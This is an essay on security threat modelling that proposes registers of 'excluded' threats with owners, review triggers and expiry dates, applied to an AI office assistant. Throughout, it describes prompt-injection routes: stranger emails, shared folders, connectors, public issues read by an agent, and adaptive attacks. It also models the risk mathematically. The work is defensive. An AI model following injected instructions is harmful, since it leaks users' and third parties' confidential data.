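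Sending a prompt injection by email to a million office assistants costs little more than sending it to one, and the attacker doesn't need to know which of them have a dangerous combination of tools. Making money from the access could still be hard, as it is with stolen bank passwords, because banks can reverse most transfers. Spies don't need to make money from access, and the SolarWinds intruders ignored nearly all of the customers they had reached.

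*Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (Allodi, 2018) criticises threat models that weigh every possible path into a system, and argues for looking more carefully at what limits real attackers. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but a lack of past attacks cannot prove that a defence is unnecessary. Herley argues that proving this would require a system that lacks the defence and will never suffer a bad outcome. Nobody can observe that a system meets the second condition, because the bad outcome may not have happened yet. New attacks, however, can show that a defence is needed. Likewise, evidence can refute an exclusion but cannot confirm it, so the decision to keep one always rests partly on judgement.

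### Whether attackers follow the declarations

Attackers show little sign of striking after an exclusion is published, or of preferring declared gaps to undeclared ones, as they would tend to do if they used published exclusions as a guide. Whoever published the unauthorised version of Cline used a weakness that nobody had declared. Infostealer developers hardly needed Chromium's FAQ to learn that any program could decrypt Chrome's cookies, since rival browsers used the same method to import a new user's data. They rewrote their malware when Google changed the defence, while the exclusion stayed the same.

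Researchers pay attention to declarations of what is out of scope, partly because these determine which reports earn a reward. AlFardan and Paterson's experiments tested a judgement that had stood in the TLS standard for years, and led to a round of patches. Publishing that judgement helped the defenders, who might otherwise have waited longer for someone to check it.

Exclusions and attacks probably coincide because designers exclude attacks that are impractical or impossible to stop, and attackers prefer attacks that nobody stops. Deleting the statement that an attack is out of scope would leave the weakness in place and make it harder for customers to notice.

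Refusing or ignoring a report may help attackers more than declaring an assumption out of scope does, because the researcher will often publish while the flaw is still there. The unauthorised Cline release came eight days after Khan published, although Cline's nightly jobs had already shown signs of tampering by then.

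## Recording exclusions and deciding when to review them

The TLS standard's judgement about timing stood for seven years, partly because nobody had the job of checking it. The makers of the office assistant could avoid this by keeping an exclusion register, which lists each exclusion with its reason, its owner and the events that should trigger a review. Parts of such a register already exist in protocol design, military planning and safety engineering. Without one, the IETF had a clearly written exclusion but no agreed way to reconsider it.

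### The IETF's argument about compromised computers

In its 2003 guidelines, the IETF assumes that an attacker controls the network but has not compromised the computers at either end. It advises authors that reviewers will assume this model unless a document disclaims it, so a new protocol can inherit the exclusion even if its designers never write it down.

Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, argued that the model was still valid but "no longer alone sufficient", partly because it had worked. Encryption had spread to most internet traffic, so attackers were moving to easier targets such as users' devices, software suppliers and companies that hold data on millions of people. Arkko and Farrell wanted designers to be suspicious of the other party even when the connection is encrypted, to plan for recovery after an attack, and to assume that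 their software will share a machine with hostile tenants and sometimes a hostile hypervisor.

Eric Rescorla, who co-wrote the guidelines, was unpersuaded. He replied, in an exchange preserved in Hardie (2020), *Possible new IAB program on Internet trust model evolution*, that a protocol for protecting communications can't do much if the endpoints are untrustworthy. He did think the guidelines felt dated because they barely mentioned the web, where one computer runs many untrusted programs that need protection from each other. Hardie largely agreed, and described this as a change in the context more than in the threat model.

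That distinction is fair, but a change of context alone can make an exclusion unsafe. An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email behaves much like a compromised computer, even though nobody has tampered with its software. The 2003 assumption still holds as written, but the person whose mail the agent reads can no longer take reassurance from it.

The debate ended without a revision. The IETF's *Internet Threat Model (model-t)* page records that the discussion programme ran from February 2020 to September 2022. The IAB, the board that oversees the internet's architecture, closed it with a note that work would "continue by other means" and that any change to policy was up to the IETF. By then, Arkko and Farrell's draft had expired, as had a 2016 proposal by Yoav Nir and Magnus Westerlund to update the Rescorla and Korver guidelines.

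Internet drafts lapse after six months unless somebody renews them, but the guidelines have no expiry date. Critics of the old assumption therefore had to keep renewing their drafts, while its defenders had to do nothing. A register with expiry dates would instead require whoever wants to keep an exclusion to renew it.

An organisation can also act on a problem it has left to others. In *What are we trying to protect*, Rescorla pointed out that the IETF doesn't manage the system of authorities that issue websites' certificates. Stephen Farrell replied, without objection from Rescorla, that the IETF had still documented Certificate Transparency, which uses public logs to expose wrongly issued certificates, because those authorities had done a bad job.

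### Writing assumptions that somebody can check

Adam Shostack's template for recording an assumption has fields for the impact if it is wrong, whom to talk to about it, and who is following up. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) describe the template in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* and also examine what people write without one. They collected 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of one real service, which delivers invoices and payslips. Students wrote 91 of the models and experts wrote five, all using STRIDE, a Microsoft method in which analysts consider six kinds of threat.

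Most of the assumptions excluded threats (58% of the students' and 74% of the experts'). Only 25% of the students' assumptions and 37% of the experts' included both a condition and its effect on the threats. A typical entry was "passwords are encrypted", and a later reader can't tell from this which threats the writer dismissed because of it. In other entries, the writer dismissed a threat without giving a reason. Only about 9% of the assumptions referred to the attacker, even implicitly.

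The students worked under time pressure on a single system, and five experts are too few for a reliable comparison. But the experts also left out the effect in most of their entries, so experience alone probably doesn't prevent this omission. Reviewers need the condition to tell when an exclusion has stopped being justified, and the effect to tell which threats to reconsider when that happens.

In *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, Shostack advises designers to look again when a change adds a trust boundary, and warns that some of the resulting threats are indirect. In his example, an administrator used to type a program's settings into a window, and the program now fetches them over the network. This adds a new component, but it also means, less obviously, that the program now needs to check settings it could previously accept without checking. The same change occurs when an AI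 assistant starts reading a shared calendar.

### Load-bearing assumptions and signposts

Any design has far more assumptions than a team can watch. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes a way to choose among them, first developed for military planners. Planners list a plan's assumptions and pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan's success depends heavily on them, and vulnerable, meaning future events could overturn them. For each of these, they set signposts, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption is broken or dangerously weak. They also plan shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

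The office assistant accepts everything in a trusted folder because its makers assume that only colleagues can write there. That assumption is load-bearing and vulnerable, because firms share folders with suppliers. An outsider gaining write access would be a signpost. Requiring an administrator to approve such access would be a shaping action. Running the folder's programs in a sandbox would be a hedging action, because it limits the damage if an outsider gets in anyway.

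Dewar warns that an organisation can forget an assumption it once wrote down, because people absorb it into routine and stop questioning it. Programmers did something similar when they copied OpenSSL's handling of the TLS timing leak. The warning also applies to plans that are succeeding, which people have the least reason to reopen.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, applied these signposts to accident prevention in 2015. Many safety indicators count accidents and near misses, so they reveal problems late. Leveson proposed monitoring the assumptions behind a system's safety controls instead, because she believed accidents often follow when those assumptions were wrong from the start or have stopped being true. For the office assistant, this would mean monitoring who can write to a trusted folder before anyone abuses it.

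UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, ties measurements to claims in a similar way. The maker writes a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, and attaches safety performance indicators, each with a threshold, to the claims in it. Suppose a maker claims that its car almost always detects pedestrians in time to stop. If late detections rise above the threshold, the claim is false, even if the car has not hit anybody, and the maker has to fix either the car or the argument.

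An exclusion justified by rarity could have an indicator of this kind, but a long quiet period is weaker evidence for a security exclusion than for a safety claim. An attacker may study an assistant's detection rate and look for ways to lower it, whereas pedestrians don't do this to a car.

### What the guidance on agents asks for

In its June 2026 brief on agent security, the Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among model developers, the companies that deploy agents, toolmakers, the outside services that agents use, and users. It recommends guidance that matches what each of them controls, and it expects existing safeguards to "need continuous reassessment through rigorous evaluation". But it does not suggest which events should start a reassessment, or recommend listing what a design leaves undefended. Without such a list, each party can assume that another has covered a threat.

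NIST's request for comments in January and its summary of the replies set no requirements. The guidance CISA announced in May builds on an organisation's existing security model, including its exclusions.

In March 2026 a participant on a W3C mailing list objected to requiring every web standard to include a threat analysis, with mitigations and accepted risks, arguing that nobody can know what all the threats will be when a standard is written. Sporny (2026) replied that W3C had required this for many years and that nobody was claiming the analysis would be final. Both points are reasonable. The requirement gets the exclusions written down, but somebody still has to review them after publication.

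### A register for the office assistant

The table below applies these ideas to the assistant's four exclusions. The entries are illustrative, and a real register would name people rather than job titles.

| Exclusion | Ground | Evidence | Who carries the risk | What fails if it is wrong | Owner | Review trigger | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers who learn from the timing or size of encrypted traffic | Hiding it would slow answers and use more bandwidth | Researchers identified topics from chatbot traffic; nobody has tested this assistant | Employees and the people they write about | Privacy of what an employee is working on | Network engineer | A new model or provider; a change in how answers stream | 30 June 2027 |
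| Harm from connectors the customer installed, including later updates | The customer chose them | None on updates or combinations | The customer's firm | Everything the connected tools can reach | Head of integrations | A new tool; a change in what a tool can do | 31 March 2027 |
| Settings and code in a trusted folder | The employee consented | Demonstrations against coding agents | The employee and the firm | Control of the employee's computer | Desktop lead | A new person with write access; changed settings that can run code; unattended use | 31 March 2027 |
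| Messages that steer the assistant into a permitted action | Success is rare, and no model fully resists | Tests with a fixed set of known attacks | The firm and anyone whose data is in the mailbox | Confidentiality of the mailbox; trust in mail the employee sends | Head of security | More than 20 untrusted items a day; a new source of input; unattended use; a model change; three reproduced reports in a quarter closed as out of scope | 31 January 2027 |

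The evidence column should distinguish tested attacks from those that have only been discussed. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had tested attacks and released material such as code. Most of that testing covered a single agent and attacks through prompts, memory or tools. Threats that unfold over a long time or involve several agents got less attention, and few studies tested attackers who adapt to a defence. Baek and colleagues caution that these gaps describe the studies they chose and may not hold for the whole field. A register entry of "no known attacks" could mean that testers tried hard and failed or that nobody tried, and these justify very different expiry dates.

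The table has a column for who carries the risk because that is often somebody other than the exclusion's owner. If a stranger's email gets the assistant to forward a contract, the customer's client, who has never heard of the assistant, may suffer most. An owner who bears none of the loss has little reason to reopen an exclusion, so the expiry date has to have consequences. One workable rule is that once an exclusion expires, the company accepts reports of the attack as vulnerabilities until somebody renews the exclusion with new evidence.

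The customer needs its own, shorter register because the assistant's makers can't see who gains access to a shared folder or which mailbox an employee connects. The makers could provide their four rows as a starting point and have the software flag the review triggers it can detect, such as a newly installed connector.

### Choosing the triggers

Adding a tool should prompt a review because it changes what a successful attack can achieve. Once an agent is connected to a mail server, for example, an injected instruction that could previously only produce a strange draft can also send it. The review should cover the new tool in combination with the existing ones, because tools that each work as intended can be exploited together, as the calendar and the command-running extension were in LayerX's attack.

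Adding a source of input changes who can send content to the model. Attachments, web pages and shared documents each have different authors, and adding one of these sources may look trivial to the person who does it. Cline's developers added such a source when they had an agent read public issues.

An exclusion justified by a person's consent or attention loses that justification when the agent runs unattended. If the assistant starts answering mail overnight, the assumption that "the employee can see what it is doing" is no longer true. The first unattended run should trigger a review, however minor the task, because people seldom announce when a trial becomes routine.

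A model change can make an exclusion safer or more dangerous. The new model may resist known injections better but still follow instructions that the old one was too weak to carry out. Test results apply only to the model version that produced them, so the evidence column should name that version. If the provider can replace a model without changing its name, the makers need to either use a fixed version or run a short set of tests every day.

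Of the triggers for review, a busy team is most likely to miss repeated reports closed as out of scope, because closing a report removes it from view. OpenClaw's published count of closed reports, for example, does not show how many described real but excluded attacks. The team should therefore record which exclusion justified closing each report. Only distinct reports that somebody has reproduced should count toward a review, or anyone could force one by sending the same complaint three times. It would also help if someone other than the person who closed the reports did the review.

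Exclusions based on the cost of an attack should also be reviewed when someone publishes a much cheaper one. Under this rule, AMD would have had to reconsider excluding memory-bus attacks when the equipment became cheap.

### The fourth row in numbers

The assistant's makers justify the fourth exclusion partly by rarity. Suppose that each untrusted item the assistant reads has a 0.1% chance of containing an injection that works, and that items are independent of one another. Write p for that chance and n for the number of items read in a day. The chance of at least one successful injection that day is

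1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

The daily chance is about 2% with 20 items a day and about 18% with 200. Over a month of 21 working days, it is about 34% at the lower volume and over 98% at the higher one. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic and do not estimate the risk of any product.

The makers could truthfully write that 99.9% of items do no harm, and the sentence would stay true while the daily risk rose ninefold. Nobody has to decide to accept that increase. An employee connects the shared support mailbox, or the assistant begins to open links as well as messages, and the volume grows. An exclusion justified by rarity therefore needs to state the volume it assumes. To keep the daily chance below some level q, the number of items must not exceed

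ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p).

For q = 2% and p = 0.1%, that gives 20 items, which is the limit in the register.

A 2% daily risk is still high for a mailbox full of contracts. To keep the chance below 1% over a working year of 5,000 items, the makers would need p to be about one in 500,000, which testing could hardly establish. When N independent trials produce no successes, the usual 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/N, so the makers would have to test around 1.5 million representative items without a single success, and start again after each change of model.

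Many office workers get more than 20 outside messages a day, so the assistant would often reach the limit. It should then lose a permission, such as sending mail without approval, but keep doing the rest of its job. If it stopped entirely, an attacker could disable it with a burst of junk mail.

The calculation also assumes that attacks succeed independently of each other. This assumption fails because all customers use the same model, so wording that fools one assistant will probably fool many. With 1,000 mailboxes receiving 20 items each, the average is 20 successes a day either way. But if the successes are linked, there could be none for months and then thousands in an afternoon, so months of clean logs would be compatible with the same average risk.

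An adaptive attacker distorts the calculation more, because p itself changes. The attacker can buy the assistant, test different wordings in private, and send only one that works, so the customer's first malicious email is nothing like a random draw from ordinary mail. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against most defences far more than 0.1% of the time. Even at a 50% success rate, an attacker would need only a few messages, well within a limit of 20.

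A volume limit therefore helps against careless mass attacks but does little against a prepared one, so the fourth row also needs a hedging action that reduces the damage a single successful attack can do. For instance, the assistant might send unprompted mail only to addresses the employee has written to before. If the makers chose Dongol's fence instead, they would need to track each of its seven deployment conditions as an assumption in the register.

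### Objections to keeping a register

A register could become one more form for security teams to fill in. Shostack acknowledged that people had come to see threat modelling as heavy and bureaucratic, and warned that too many small steps and rules turn it into a chore. Even Chromium's much-praised threat model still contains a forecast from May 2018. A neglected register may be worse than none if customers take it as proof that somebody is monitoring the exclusions.

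The best protection is to keep the register short. A design may have hundreds of assumptions, but only those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable need a row. The triggers can go in the programmers' existing bug tracker, as Shostack recommends for checking assumptions, so that a new connector automatically opens a task. An owner could still renew every row in five minutes. Requiring each renewal to cite evidence newer than the previous renewal would make that harder, though a determined owner could satisfy the rule with a weak test.

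Publishing a list of exclusions lets more people examine it. Some people will object that it also gives attackers a guide, but attackers have shown little sign of needing one. Van Landuyt and Joosen give the example of SecureDrop, a system through which sources send documents to journalists anonymously. Its developers publish its security assumptions for anyone to examine, although its users may face capable adversaries. Dewar suggests presenting such a list as all the load-bearing assumptions the team could think of, because a newcomer will often notice an obvious omission.

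Publishing some parts of the register could help attackers. An attacker who knows that the assistant drops a power after 20 items will send 19, and detailed results from failed tests could save an attacker some work. The makers could publish the exclusions, the reasons for them, who carries the risk and the kinds of event that lead to a review, while keeping exact thresholds and test failures they haven't fixed private.

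Time is a harder problem for small projects. Shostack (2014) estimates in *Threat Modeling* that a small start-up could model its whole system in a few hours to a week, or longer if its data is especially sensitive. Drawing the data flows of one large online service took four people several months. These rough figures predate AI agents, whose models and tools change more often than most software did then. But once the exclusions are known, a register takes much less work than a full threat model, and four rows should take an afternoon.

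Reviewing exclusions takes more time than writing them down, and a lone volunteer like the one who maintained XZ Utils may not have that time. For such a project, a reasonable minimum is a single line stating what the software doesn't defend against and when anyone last checked. Companies that build products on the software have the resources to keep the fuller register, and they are accountable to their customers.

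### Evidence that these methods prevent incidents

There is very little direct evidence. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen reported in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* that nobody had measured the cost and effectiveness of STRIDE, despite its popularity. They used 57 students to measure how many valid threats people find per hour and how accurate the results are. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes earlier studies as either inconclusive on some measures of performance or lacking information about the people doing the analysis. Finding more threats during analysis may lead to fewer successful attacks, but these measures can't establish that.

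Dewar admits that the surprises a method has prevented are hard to count, and offers examples instead. In late 2000, planners at a manufacturing company were surprised to learn that their plans assumed continued economic growth. The market fell before they had finished considering a downturn. By Dewar's own account, the company was still not entirely prepared, so the method had found the right assumption too late for the company to use the warning fully.

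The older cases can serve as a rough test of the method. An expiry date might have led somebody to measure the TLS timing channel before 2013. A trigger for new sources of input would have applied on the day Cline added its issue-sorting agent, eleven days before Khan reported the flaw. But that would have required somebody to have written down the assumption about the shared cache. No trigger in the assistant's register would have exposed Spectre. The test is also biased in the method's favor, because anyone who already knows how an attack worked can choose a trigger that would have caught it.

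A proper comparison of organisations with and without registers would need many organisations and several years, and those with registers probably differ in other ways, such as having larger security teams. A single company can still measure how often its reviews change an exclusion, add a defence or produce a new test. If two years of reviews have changed nothing, the review triggers may be badly chosen, or owners may be renewing entries without checking them. The company could find out which by asking an outsider to attack one of the exclusions.
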